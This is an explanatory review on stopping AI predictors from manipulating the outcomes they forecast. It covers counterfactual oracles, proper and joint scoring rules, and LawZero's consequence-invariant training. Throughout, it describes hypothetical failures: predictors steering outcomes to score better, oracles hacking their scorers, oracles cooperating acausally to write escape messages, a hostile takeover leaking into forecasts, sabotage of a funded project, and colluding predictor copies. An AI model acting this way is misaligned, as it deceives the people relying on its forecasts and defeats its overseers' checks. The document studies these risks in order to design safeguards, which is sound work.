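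This makes deception harder, because a deceptive predictor can't tell training questions from the rest. But at an erasure rate of 5%, its first distorted forecast has a 95% chance of reaching readers before training can penalise one like it. The guarantee also covers only the questions, not the outcomes, since concerts sell out 40% of the time after an erasure and 50% after a forecast of 0.4.

Gradient descent on recorded results already ignores a forecast's influence, so erasing forecasts helps most when the training would otherwise reward that influence. Reinforcement learning on published forecasts would push the newspaper's forecast towards 1. On erased forecasts, the expected loss is 0.24 for an answer of 0.4 and 0.60 for an answer of 1, so reinforcement learning would push the forecast towards 0.4. An outer loop that compared two versions of the predictor on concerts whose forecasts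 were erased would also choose the more accurate one.

But erasing an answer does not undo the effects of earlier answers. If a news recommender's published predictions drive away erratic readers in March, its hidden predictions in April will be about readers who are easier to predict. An outer loop that compared versions of the recommender over both months could reward driving those readers away, even if it counted only hidden predictions. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require each reward to depend on a single episode and nothing later.

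### Tampering and concern for later questions

Wei Dai at first thought that a simple automatic scorer would rule out cheating. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, objected that the scorer is a physical machine, so the developer would still be "running a system that is looking for ways to hurt you". Christiano replied that gradient descent would not train the oracle to hack its scorer, and that the main question was what goals might arise inside the trained network.

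Wei Dai then changed his mind about how much the design had solved. One network might try to minimise the true distance between its answer and the outcome, while another might try to minimise the number the scorer reports. They would behave identically until one of them had a chance to hack the scorer. Even the first network might try to change the outcome if it escaped its computer. The developer wants a network that minimises its error while acting as if it could not affect the outcome, which Wei Dai called "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

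An oracle might also care about its score on later questions. A commenter named Ofer described a training method that would produce this. The method replaces all the model's parameters with random ones whenever the model fails, and otherwise leaves them unchanged. After a very long time, the surviving model will probably be one whose behaviour helps it keep succeeding. Wei Dai replied that gradient descent works differently, because it weakens whatever raises the present loss, and Ofer agreed. Ofer still thought the argument might apply to evolutionary methods, which select models much as an outer loop does.

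Evan Hubinger thought that gradient descent could produce a far-sighted oracle anyway, if far-sighted systems are simpler than ones that care only about the present question. For example, a reinforcement learning system learns to value later rewards within an episode, and might also come to value rewards after the episode ends. Wei Dai answered that a counterfactual oracle gives only one answer per episode, so it need not learn to value later rewards. That is a good reason to keep episodes short, but neither had experimental evidence about which kind of system training would produce.

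### Several oracles at once

A counterfactual oracle forecasts what will happen if nobody reads its answer, but people may still read another oracle's. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. In the concert example, a second oracle that expected no further replacement would answer 0.4, and the newspaper would publish this unless that answer was erased too. The first oracle should then answer 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.495. If the newspaper kept asking new oracles until it could publish an answer, each oracle's best answer would be the self-consistent forecast, 0.6.

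Separate organisations could cause the same problem without meaning to. Suppose two newspapers share readers, run identical oracles, and each hide 5% of answers independently. When one hides its answer, the other usually publishes, so both oracles learn from concerts that a forecast has affected, and they settle at about 0.58. A shared random draw that hid both answers together would bring them back to 0.4, but the competitors would have to agree to use it.

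Another solution might be to have each oracle assume that every later answer will be hidden too. But five erasures in a row would happen about once in three million attempts, so the oracle would be forecasting a very unusual world, in which its users had probably become frustrated and changed their behavior.

Oracles that reason alike might also cooperate without communicating. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* distinguishes causal oracles, which consider only what their own prediction causes, from acausal ones, which do not treat everything else as fixed. An acausal oracle might reason that if it writes a message designed to free oracles, similar oracles will do the same. People will read some of those messages, and a freed system could then reward all the oracles, including those whose answers stayed hidden. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams effectively assume an agent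 that reasons causally, so the arrows in the earlier table do not rule this out.

### Answers from a dangerous world

An oracle with no harmful aims could still pass on a harmful answer. One entry in *Contest* proposed that the developers promise to write a useful message to their past selves a week after any erasure. The oracle would predict this message, which might contain scientific papers or warnings of disasters. The same commenter noticed that if a hostile AI took control during a week when the oracle's answer stayed hidden, the AI would write the message. An accurate oracle would predict the AI's message, and people in the real world would read it.

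The danger grows if people use oracles continually. Next week's message could include a prediction of the following week's message, and so on, so a takeover decades from now could influence what people read today. Another commenter suggested that after an erasure, people stop using oracles until the period covered by the hidden forecast is over. A message written during that week could not then draw on later predictions. Erasures are rare, so an insurance scheme could compensate customers for the interruption. The first commenter called this "a big improvement".

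A takeover within the week would still be a problem, though shorter forecasting periods make it less likely. The hostile AI would also have to spend effort helping itself in a world other than its own, which it might not care about. The risk also depends heavily on the kind of answer. A page of text could contain instructions or computer code, but the probability that a concert will sell out has little room for either.

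### A predictor with no model of itself

A different proposal keeps the scoring unchanged and relies on the predictor not modeling the forecasts as its own. John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that ordinary machine learning already works this way. A predictor may learn that a forecasting machine exists and is usually right, but it models that machine like any other object. Steven Byrnes proposed a similar "self-unaware" oracle the same year.

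Maxwell compares this with a stock analyst who is about to call a company overvalued. The analyst realises that publishing the opinion would make the price fall, and looks for a column that would still be true after publication. A program that only turns data into forecasts does not perform this extra search. The predictor also can't use its answer as an input, because it has not produced the answer yet. A full simulation of itself would contain another simulation, and so on without end, so it could use only a rough description of itself.

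Hubinger doubted that such a predictor would stay unaware of itself. Once its training data contained enough about the forecasting machine, the network would hold the same information twice, once for making predictions and once for describing the machine that makes them. Training tends to favour simpler networks, and a network that used one copy for both purposes would be simpler. Maxwell replied that a network does not automatically know how it works, just as people do not understand their brains by having them. Using one copy would make it easy for the predictor to predict its own forecasts, but would not necessarily lead it to recognise them as its own. Neither of them tested this.

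Lukas Finnveden traced part of the disagreement to the training method. A predictor trained on a fixed archive gains nothing by recognising itself. But if the developer publishes each forecast and rewards the predictor for being right, a predictor that accounts for the effect of its forecasts will score better, and training will favour it. Maxwell accepted this for reinforcement learning but was thinking of ordinary supervised learning.

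Even a predictor that never recognises itself can end up making self-fulfilling forecasts. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, gave an example in which a predictor announces either A or B. If it announces A, A happens 99% of the time, and if it announces B, B always happens. The predictor assumes that its announcements have no effect, and announces each outcome as often as it expects that outcome to occur. If it starts by announcing B half the time, B happens 50.5% of the time. It therefore raises its estimate and announces B slightly more often, which makes B more common still, until it announces B every time.

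Similarly, without a model of itself, the newspaper's predictor would treat the printed forecast as another fact about the world and learn what usually follows it. Repeated retraining would therefore still move its forecast to 0.6, whereas a counterfactual oracle would keep answering 0.4.

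## Scoring rules and competition between predictors

A counterfactual oracle's score doesn't reward influence, but its published forecasts don't account for their own effect on readers. It would be simpler to publish every forecast and find a scoring rule under which honest forecasts score best. Squared error also rewards making events more certain, but there are infinitely many other proper scoring rules, and one of them might avoid this problem.

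### What a better scoring rule can do

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule (one with no ties for the best forecast) and every self-consistent forecast strictly between 0 and 1, outcomes can respond to forecasts in a way that makes some other forecast score better. This can happen even when only one forecast is self-consistent.

The incentive to influence an event comes from the scoring rule being strictly proper. Let G(p) be the average score of an honest forecast for an event with probability p. A rule is strictly proper only if the graph of G curves upwards. Honest forecasts therefore score higher on average at some probabilities than at others, and a predictor that can change the event's probability raises its expected score by moving it towards the higher-scoring ones.

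Treutlein, Hudson and colleagues, in *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, compare a predictor that can influence the outcome to a trader. Suppose an event has a 60% chance, and the trader has bought many contracts that pay $1 if it happens, at prices up to 60 cents. Buying one more at 62 cents is still profitable on average if the purchase raises the event's chance to 61%, because the trader loses one cent on the new contract but gains one cent on each of the others.

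Such cases are not rare. The accuracy term is zero at a self-consistent forecast, so that forecast can score best only if the influence term is zero there too. Under squared error, the influence term is zero only if the forecast is exactly 0.5 or the outcome does not respond to small changes in the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if the response is smooth and drawn at random, without favouring any exact value, the probability that both terms are zero at the same forecast is zero. The result does not cover forecasts of exactly 0 or 1.

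The error may still be small. Let L be the most that the event's probability can change per unit change in the forecast. If p is the best-scoring forecast and r the probability that results from it, then for a yes-or-no event

|p − r| ≤ L × |G′(p)| / G″(p).

The numerator measures how much the predictor gains from a change in the event's probability, and the denominator measures how heavily the rule penalises a misreport. For squared error, the right-hand side is L × |p − 0.5|, so the error is at most L/2. For example, if the self-consistent forecast is 0.6 and the response has a slope of 0.2, the best-scoring forecast is about 0.63 and the event happens about 61% of the time. When L is below 1, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the self-consistent one is at most the bound divided by 1 − L.

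With two outcomes, a developer can make the error arbitrarily small. If G(p) = e^(Kp), the bound on the error is L/K, so when L = 0.5, setting K = 50 keeps the error within one percentage point. But the penalty for a small misreport is about 4,000 times as large when the true probability is 2/3 as when it is 1/2, so a network trained on this score would learn very little about events with even odds. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule with such a tight bound has this problem. With three outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response of a given strength.

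In computations for 948 random responses with five outcomes, the best-scoring forecasts under squared error were an average distance of 0.10 from the resulting probabilities, and more than 0.138 away in a quarter of cases. The size of the error also depends on the scoring rule. With two outcomes and a slope of 0.25, the best-scoring forecast can be wrong by up to 12.5 percentage points under squared error, but only by about five under the logarithmic score.

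A developer who knows more about how people respond to forecasts can do better. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of rules that avoids manipulation in one particular model of influence. A developer can also choose which outcomes a rule favours. Suppose a predictor of bank failures receives one extra point whenever the bank survives. The rule is still proper, because the bonus doesn't depend on the forecast. In the earlier bank example, the 30% forecast now scores 0.49 on average and the 95% forecast only 0.0025, so the predictor no longer gains by causing a run. However, it would now gain by misleading depositors if that kept the bank open.

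### Forecasts that inform a choice

Another approach is to have the predictor forecast what would happen under each possible response to its forecasts. If a forecast affects the outcome only through people's response, a forecast that already assumes a particular response can't change the outcome it predicts. People can then compare the forecasts and choose the response whose predicted outcome they like best.

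The predictor can now influence the choice. Suppose a firm can fund one of two projects. Project A always yields 30. Project B yields 100 with probability 0.5 and nothing otherwise, an average of 50. The predictor states each project's chance of paying out, and the firm scores only the forecast for the project it funds, since it never sees how the other would have done.

If the predictor gives its honest estimate for B, the firm funds B and the expected squared error is 0.25. If it gives B a 20% chance instead, B appears to be worth only 20, so the firm funds A. A pays out as predicted, and the error is zero. The false prediction improves the predictor's score but costs the firm 20 on average, and it is never tested because the firm doesn't fund B.

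Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes a more serious case, in which a hospital uses forecasts to decide whether to give patients extra care. Suppose a patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. Honest forecasts lead the hospital to give the care, and the expected squared error is 0.16. If the predictor falsely forecasts a 95% chance of death with extra care, the hospital withholds it. The 90% forecast for a patient without extra care is still correct, and its expected squared error is only 0.09.

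In 2010 Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that this problem is general. If a decision maker always picks the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that a single predictor will reveal the best option. There are two ways around this result that still use a single predictor, but both have drawbacks.

One approach is to choose partly at random. Chen, Kash, Ruberry and colleagues (2014) showed in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that a scoring rule can strictly reward honest forecasts about every option only if every option has some chance of being chosen. If the firm funded A 5% of the time, for example, it could multiply the loss on A by 20 whenever it did so. With each project's loss weighted this way, every forecast would count equally on average, and the predictor would gain nothing by steering the choice.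 Hudson objects that people can't credibly promise to take a terrible option now and then, and that options with a very small chance of being chosen would require enormous amounts of training data.

The other is to pay the predictor a share of the result. With 1% of the yield, it would earn 0.5 on average from B and 0.3 from A, so it would recommend B. The firm could also offer more shares at gradually rising prices, and the predictor would reveal B's average value by buying until the price reached 50. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) proved that a lone predictor's pay can't strictly reward honesty about anything in the outcome forecast beyond this average without distorting the recommendation. The firm would not learn whether B offers a certain 50 or a 50% chance of 100. The firm would also have to put a value on every outcome, and the predictor would have a stake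 in the result.

### Scoring each predictor against a rival

Hudson's joint scoring rules need neither random choices nor a value for each outcome. The firm asks two predictors about both projects and scores only the forecasts for the project it funds:

score of predictor 1 = loss of predictor 2 − loss of predictor 1.

Predictor 2's score is the negative of Predictor 1's, so the two scores always add up to zero. With more than two predictors, each one's score is the average loss of the others minus its own loss.

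The firm also needs a rule for handling disagreement. In Hudson's main version it believes whichever forecast makes a project look better, then funds the more valuable project. If both predictors are honest about A, these are the expected results:

| Chance of B succeeding, according to predictors 1 and 2 | Project funded | Losses | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | B | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0 and 0 |
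| 0.2 and 0.2 | A | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 0.2 and 0.5 | B | 0.34 and 0.25 | −0.09 and +0.09 |

Steering the firm to A lowers both predictors' losses by 0.25, so the difference between them stays the same. If both understate B's chance, either can gain 0.09 by switching to the truth, because the firm will believe the higher forecast and fund B. Either can also gain by correcting a shared exaggeration. If B's real chance were 0.2 and both predictors said 0.5, the firm would fund B. Either predictor could then gain 0.09 by switching to 0.2, because the firm would still fund B based on the other's forecast.

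Hudson proved that this holds for any finite list of options and outcomes, provided there are at least two predictors and all of them know the true probabilities. In every equilibrium, where no predictor can gain by changing only its own forecasts, the decision maker takes the option it would have chosen with full information, and every predictor is honest about that option. Hudson also proved that a symmetric scoring rule can achieve this result only if it has essentially this zero-sum form, and concluded that the right incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

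The guarantee is weaker for the options not taken, because a predictor's score doesn't depend on whether it is honest about them. A decision maker could require honesty about every option by always picking one on which the predictors disagree, but then any small error would make the choice practically random. Hudson's better solution is to choose at random among only the acceptable options. Under mild conditions, predictors must then be honest about every option that could be chosen, and the decision maker never has to risk a disastrous one.

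A firm may also be reluctant to ignore the less favourable forecast. Averaging the forecasts works with two predictors if the firm's preferences meet a standard consistency condition, which they do if it maximises average yield. If one predictor puts B's chance at 0, the other can put it at 0.7. The average of 0.35 gets B funded, and the second predictor gains 0.21.

With four predictors, averaging can fail. If all of them give B no chance, one acting alone can raise the average only to 0.25, so the firm funds A and every predictor scores 0. Hudson proved in the 2024 preprint of *Joint Scoring Rules* that averaging works for any number of predictors if groups of them can change their forecasts together. In this example, three predictors could all switch to 0.5, get B funded, and each gain about 0.08 from the fourth.

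### Experiments with joint scoring

Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight possible actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A random neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated user was more likely to choose actions whose forecasts looked better. Hudson included the forecasts' effect on the user's choice in the gradient so that ordinary training would reward steering that choice.

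With ordinary scoring, the trained networks became very accurate about the chosen action because they steered the user towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's average benefit levelled off. With joint scoring, both kinds of accuracy improved and the user's benefit kept rising.

In one version, each network competed with a frozen copy of itself, which gave identical forecasts. The network's score was therefore always zero, but its gradient was not, because the gradient was calculated with the copy's forecast held fixed. Joint scoring replaces the loss in the influence term with the difference between the two losses. That difference is zero when the forecasts are identical, so only the accuracy term remains.

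Competing with a frozen copy therefore has nearly the same effect as training on recorded outcomes. Joint scoring is more useful when something else, such as an outer loop, would otherwise favour forecasts for their effects.

In a second version, Hudson used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two different forecasts from the same network. Starting from networks that had already learned to steer, this version removed the steering significantly faster and more completely than training without the influence term. It also did better than the frozen copy, but that difference was not statistically significant. Hudson suggests that small disagreements help because the more accurate forecaster gains if the user picks the action in dispute. The main results also held with squared error instead of the logarithmic score, and with averaged forecasts. The simulation was far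 simpler than real decisions, and Hudson calls for tests with real-world data.

### Unequal knowledge and collusion

If the predictors don't all estimate the probabilities correctly, one of them can gain by misreporting. Suppose B's real chance of success is 25%, so A is the better project. Predictor 1 estimates B's chance correctly, but predictor 2 estimates it at 5%. If both report their estimates, the firm funds A and both score 0. If predictor 1 reports 35% instead, the firm funds B. Predictor 1's forecast is then wrong by 0.1 and its rival's by 0.2, so predictor 1 gains 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03 by steering the firm to the worse project, because its rival's estimate for that project is less accurate.

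Hudson considers this less worrying when both forecasts come from one model, and the experiments with dropout didn't produce dishonesty. But two copies of a model may also coordinate more easily. Predictors can't collude to raise their total score, which is always zero. However, if both had another reason to want the firm to fund A, they could both understate B without lowering their scores. The only deterrent is the 0.09 that either could gain by breaking the agreement.

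Even without an agreement, the score might give identical copies no reason to be honest, because a copy that expects the other to match its forecast will expect a score of 0 whatever it predicts. Hudson's theorem excludes this case by assuming that each predictor treats the others' forecasts as fixed. Computing the gradient with the other copy frozen makes the same assumption, but it does not guarantee that the trained model will reason that way.

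### Influence that bypasses the choice

The theorem also assumes that once the firm has chosen a project, the forecasts have no further effect on its outcome. This may fail if the options are too vague. For example, "Fund B" doesn't specify who will run the project, and a forecast could influence that decision. Hudson therefore recommends describing options in detail, and proves that the number of comparisons need only grow with the logarithm of the number of options. By repeatedly choosing between two halves of the list, a firm could find the best of 1,024 detailed plans in ten comparisons.

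Detail doesn't help if the forecast changes how people carry out the plan. Suppose the firm has already chosen B, and its staff work harder when the published forecast, q, is higher, so B succeeds with probability 0.2 + 0.6q. The self-consistent forecast is 0.5, with an expected squared error of 0.25. A lone predictor would score better by publishing 0 or 1, either of which has an expected squared error of 0.20.

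Competition fixes this if the rival reads the published forecast before making its own, because it can then give the true resulting probability. If the first predictor publishes 0, the rival answers 0.2 and the first predictor scores −0.04. Publishing 0.5 scores 0, which is the best it can do. But if the rival has to answer without seeing the published forecast and forecasts 0.5, the first predictor gains by publishing 0 and discouraging the staff. B's chance falls to 20%, which is closer to 0 than to 0.5, so the first predictor scores 0.3² − 0.2² = 0.05.

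Even a rival that sees the published forecast does not prevent a harmful self-consistent one. In the bank example, forecasts of 30% and 95% would both score 0, so the scoring would no longer reward the predictor for causing the bank run, but it would not penalize it either.

Joint scoring also fails if a predictor can act on the world other than through its predictions. Suppose both predictors have access to the firm's computers, and the rival honestly gives B a 50% chance of success. The first predictor could say that B will fail and then sabotage it. Its loss would be 0 and its rival's 0.25, so it would gain 0.25, as much as a lone predictor would gain from the same sabotage.

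## Training on fixed data without regard to consequences

A counterfactual oracle and a pair of competing predictors are both scored on events that happen after they answer. Their guarantees therefore depend on how a predictor can affect those events, and fail if it can sabotage a project or tamper with its scorer. Bengio and colleagues propose consequence-invariant training, in which the predictor learns from a dataset that is complete before training starts, and nothing that happens after it publishes an answer can be used to reward or penalize it.

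The predictor is the central part of Scientist AI, which the nonprofit LawZero is developing. It takes a statement and any background information, and returns the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the predictor returns 0.05.

### The dataset and the target

Training aims at a Bayesian posterior, a set of probabilities that combines a prior with the data. The prior gives every possible explanation of the data a starting weight, and favours short explanations by halving the weight for each extra binary digit in the explanation's description. Bayes' rule then multiplies each weight by the probability that the explanation gives to the data, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

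Suppose the newspaper considers only two explanations of concert sales. In the first, half of all concerts sell out whatever the newspaper prints. In the second, a printed forecast of q makes the chance of selling out 0.3 + 0.5q. The second explanation takes one more bit to describe, so it starts with a weight of 1/3 and the first starts with 2/3.

The dataset contains two concerts. One did not sell out after a forecast of 0, and the other sold out after a forecast of 1. The first explanation gives these results a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the second gives them 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. After the update, the second explanation has a weight of about 0.53. If the newspaper prints a forecast of 1 for the next concert, the posterior chance of a sell-out is an average over both explanations:

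0.53 × 0.8 + 0.47 × 0.5 = 0.66.

If the second explanation is true, the real chance is 80%, so the target itself is wrong. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it approximates the posterior, and accept that an honest predictor may be mistaken when data are scarce. Their argument relies on the calculation being unaffected by whether anybody would benefit from a sell-out.

Write D for the dataset, P₀ for the prior and P for the posterior. The probability of y given x is then

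P(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D).

The training objective, J, must be zero if the predictor answers every question with the posterior probability, and positive otherwise. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly when the explanations cover the whole world, so a real predictor would only approximate it. More computation would improve the approximation, while more data would change the posterior itself.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), the first full description of Scientist AI, explains that each question should have only one best answer because, if several answers tied for the lowest loss, a hidden goal could influence which one the predictor gives without increasing its loss. Ties can occur when a question assumes something impossible, such as a concert that both sold out and had empty seats. The probability of y given x is the probability of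 both divided by the probability of x. If x is impossible, this is 0/0, so any answer fits the objective equally well. Developers therefore have to detect and reject such questions.

### What training may not reward

LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer on Brazil's team who predicts that Brazil will lose a World Cup match and then throws the game. The footballer could not make a prediction about an archived match come true this way, because its result is already fixed.

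Even with a fixed archive, a developer can consider consequences when choosing between trained predictors. Bengio and colleagues therefore bar the training objective, the rule for updating the parameters, and the rule for choosing among saved versions, or checkpoints, from favouring a predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers. The ban covers real consequences, predicted ones, and ones that the developers merely want.

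This rules out reinforcement learning on published forecasts. It also rules out the newspaper's two-season comparison, which favoured a forecaster that always announced 1. The newspaper may still choose between checkpoints, but only by measures it can calculate from the fixed dataset, such as error on old concerts.

The ban applies even when a developer is trying to prevent harm. Suppose a developer simulated releasing ten checkpoints and kept the one that caused the least harm in the simulation. That choice would reward a predictor for its effects on the world. In Scientist AI, a separate program called the scaffold is responsible for preventing harm instead. It uses the predictor to estimate the risks of publishing an answer and withholds the answer if they are too high.

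Bengio and colleagues call the predictor "disinterested". They write in the introduction on LawZero's website that it "has no stake" in the outcomes of its predictions, and in the paper dated 14 July 2026 that it "is given no stake". The second wording is more accurate, because the ban restricts training and does not directly establish what goals a trained network has. A separate argument, about how rare dangerous predictors are, has to address goals that arise by accident.

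The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, so the same question always gets the same answer. This makes it harder for the predictor to carry out a plan over many answers, although a question can contain a record of earlier answers.

### From ignoring its answers to forecasting their effects

A predictor trained on old records still has to answer questions about events that its answers will affect. In 2025, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggested asking it about a world where its answers have no effect, for example because somebody deletes them immediately. A counterfactual oracle answers the same question, but learns from cases where the developer actually hides its answer.

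The obvious objection is that people want forecasts that are accurate after people read them. Like a counterfactual oracle, the predictor would give a 0.4 chance of selling out to concerts that sell out half the time once the newspaper prints that forecast.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) had also pointed out that people are unlikely to ignore a powerful predictor, so a world where they do is probably unusual in other ways, and the forecast would reflect this. Other AI systems could also still influence that world. Hubinger and colleagues were "generally pessimistic" about the approach. They had somewhat more hope for asking about a world with no powerful AI at all, but that world is even further from the one where people would use the forecast.

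By March 2026 LawZero had changed its approach. In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) acknowledged that a predictor risks systematic error if it ignores its own influence. But a predictor that accounts for its influence may have an incentive to choose self-fulfilling answers. Their solution was to include the published answer in the question. During training, developers would ask only for the probability of an event if the predictor were to publish the answer q, repeating the question for different values of q.

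For the newspaper, the right answers are 0.3 if it prints 0, 0.55 if it prints 0.5, and 0.8 if it prints 1. Take the last of these questions and suppose the predictor answers a. The expected squared error is

(a − 0.8)² + 0.16.

The predictor can remove the first term by answering 0.8. It can't reduce the 0.16, which comes from uncertainty about the concert, because the question fixes what the newspaper prints. An ordinary published forecast would affect both terms.

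Questions of this kind also have a single right answer when several different forecasts would each come true if made. In the bank example, the predictor can report the chance of failure after each forecast without choosing between the forecasts.

### Published answers as interventions

The July 2026 paper gives these questions a precise meaning by treating the predictor's estimate and the published answer as different variables. The network calculates the estimate, and the scaffold then publishes an answer, which is an event in the world that can cause other events. A question can fix the published answer with the notation do(publish q), which comes from the mathematical study of causation and means that somebody sets the answer to q, whatever would otherwise have determined it.

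Setting a forecast is different from learning what it was. Suppose for now that readers ignore the newspaper's forecasts. Half the concerts are by famous bands, which sell out 90% of the time, and half are by unknown bands, which sell out 30% of the time. The newspaper knows which bands are playing and prints accurate forecasts of 0.9 and 0.3. Someone who sees a forecast of 0.9 can infer that the band is famous and that the chance of a sell-out is 90%. But if the newspaper prints 0.9 for a randomly chosen concert, the chance is still 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60%. A predictor that did not distinguish these cases would wrongly treat high forecasts as a cause of sell-outs.

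Bengio and colleagues therefore require that do(publish q) change the predictor's beliefs about the future but not its beliefs about the past, such as which band the concert hall booked. They suggest two ways to teach the predictor this. Developers can sample possible explanations of the data and generate questions about what would follow from an intervention under each one. Developers can also set up simple real situations in which a forecast affects an outcome, and add the results to the dataset before training starts.

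The method assumes that the future follows the same causal rules as the past, so the predictor uses how readers reacted to forecasts last year to work out how they will react next year. It will be less reliable about the effects of answers unlike any that people have seen. For example, if every forecast in the newspaper's archive was between 0.3 and 0.6, the predictor's estimate of what would happen after a forecast of 1 depends heavily on the prior. Fornasiere and colleagues describe evaluating such questions accurately as an open problem.

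Training can also simulate longer chains of events that include the predictor's own answers. For these simulations, the July paper adds a rule that no training signal may pass back through the published answer to the predictor. Otherwise the program would trace the loss back through the simulated readers' reaction, which would restore the influence term.

LawZero replies to the objection about accuracy that the predictor can predict the effects of every possible forecast, so the scaffold can search for one that would still be correct after people had read it. In the newspaper example, that forecast is 0.6 instead of 0.4. The scaffold makes this choice rather than the trained network, but choosing what to publish can bring influence back in other ways.

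### Keeping forecasts from changing explanations of the past

A predictor uses the same beliefs to explain old data and to forecast the future. Training could therefore go wrong in a less obvious way, by changing a belief about the past to make the future look easier to predict.

Suppose 40% of the concerts in the newspaper's archive sold out. A network stores two numbers: m, its estimate of that share, and f, its forecast for the next concert. It also practises on simulated concerts, which sell out with probability m. The expected squared errors are

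- (m − 0.4)² + 0.24 on the archive
- (f − m)² + m(1 − m) on the simulated concerts.

If f equals m, the archive loss has a slope of 2(m − 0.4) with respect to m, and the simulation loss has a slope of 1 − 2m. These slopes add up to 0.2 for every m, so gradient descent will reduce both m and f to 0 if f keeps up with m. The network would then forecast that no concert ever sells out, because this makes its simulated concerts perfectly predictable.

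Bengio and colleagues describe an objective that avoids this:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; D) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past)).

Q_past is the predictor's answers about the dataset, its causes and the rules that explain it. Q_future is its answers about the future, including the effects of publishing a forecast. The stop-gradient, sg, treats the explanations as fixed while training the forecasts. In the example, only the archive can now change m, which settles at 0.4, and f converges to the same value. The forecasts still use information from the explanations, but a forecast's loss doesn't influence which explanation training favors.

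This is enough to satisfy the ban on consequence-dependent signals, though Bengio and colleagues would accept other ways. A large network may be harder to divide than this example because it usually uses the same parameters for both kinds of question. Training on the future could then alter the explanations by changing those parameters. The archive loss would tend to correct such changes, but the formula alone does not rule them out.

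### A definition based on shuffling the future

The ban forbids explicit signals, but a program could favour some outcomes without containing any instruction to do so. Bengio and colleagues therefore also define neutrality between outcomes mathematically, based on symmetry. If two possible futures are equally probable and differ only in what happens, training should treat them alike.

They begin with the set of all possible worlds, where a world is a complete description of the past and future. A shuffle, σ, rearranges these worlds. It pairs each world with exactly one other world, or with itself, and must meet two conditions:

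1. Each world has the same past as the world that replaces it.
2. Every set of worlds has the same prior probability after the shuffle as before.

For example, suppose someone will toss a fair coin tomorrow. Swapping each world where it lands heads with the matching world where it lands tails is a valid shuffle. If rain has a 5% chance, swapping rain with no rain is not valid, because a set of worlds with probability 0.05 would replace one with probability 0.95. Valid shuffles usually have to rearrange much more than one event, since everything that depends on the coin must change with it. There are still many valid shuffles, because the paper models chance as a supply of random binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and swapping 0 and 1 in any future digit gives a valid shuffle.

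Let σy be the statement that y becomes after the shuffle. If y is "heads", σy is "tails". The definition then has three parts:

- A predictor is consequence-invariant if Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx) for every shuffle and every pair of questions it can answer.
- An objective is consequence-invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ), where σQ is the predictor that answers each question as Q would answer the shuffled version.
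- A training process is consequence-invariant if it is as likely to turn σQ into σQ′ as it is to turn Q into Q′.

Bengio and colleagues require the last two but not the first. A network starts with random errors, so it may give heads a probability of 0.7. Training only has to correct such errors evenly. If it tends to move a predictor from 0.7 to 0.6, it must tend just as strongly to move one from 0.3 to 0.4. A bonus for coins that land heads would break this symmetry if the forecasts could affect the coin.

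### Why the posterior passes

The proof that the posterior itself is consequence-invariant takes only a few steps. The dataset belongs to the past, so no shuffle changes it, and σD = D. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(σy | σx) = P₀(σy and σx and D) / P₀(σx and D).

Since σD = D, the top of the fraction is the prior probability of the shuffled version of "y and x and D", and the bottom is that of the shuffled version of "x and D". Shuffles preserve prior probabilities, so the fraction equals

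P₀(y and x and D) / P₀(x and D) = P(y | x).

So if training reaches its target exactly, the resulting predictor does not favor one future over another when the prior and the past give no basis for distinguishing them. This does not guarantee accuracy, since a predictor that answered 0.5 to every question would have the same property. The result also applies only at the end of a perfect training run, so Bengio and colleagues need a separate condition on the training process.

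### A random walk that follows its forecasts

The paper's main example shows what the definition rules out. A marker starts at 0 on the integers and moves one step left or right at a time. Before each step, the predictor publishes a forecast of the probability that the marker will move right. If this forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4, it becomes the actual probability. A lower forecast makes the probability 1/4, and a higher one makes it 3/4.

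Every forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 therefore matches the true probability. A predictor could move the marker towards +10 by announcing 3/4 whenever it is to the left of +10 and 1/4 whenever it is to the right. Checking forecasts against outcomes would never reveal the steering, because each forecast would be perfectly calibrated. Scoring them by squared error would encourage some steering, since the expected loss is 0.25 for a forecast of 1/2 and 0.1875 for a forecast of 1/4 or 3/4.

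Now exchange left and right throughout the future. This shuffle flips the random digits that decide each step and replaces every published forecast q with 1 − q. If the prior treats all published forecasts as equally likely, the shuffle preserves it. A consequence-invariant predictor must then satisfy

Q(right | position z) = 1 − Q(right | position −z).

At position 0, this means the forecast must be 1/2. If the predictor gives 3/4 at position 5, it must give 1/4 at position −5, which pushes the marker further from +10. So no consequence-invariant predictor can steer the marker towards +10 from every starting point.

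The same example shows why an objective that rewards an outcome is not consequence-invariant. A predictor that steers towards +10 and its mirror image, which steers towards −10, are equally accurate. A consequence-invariant objective must give them the same score, but an objective that rewards reaching +10 gives them different scores.

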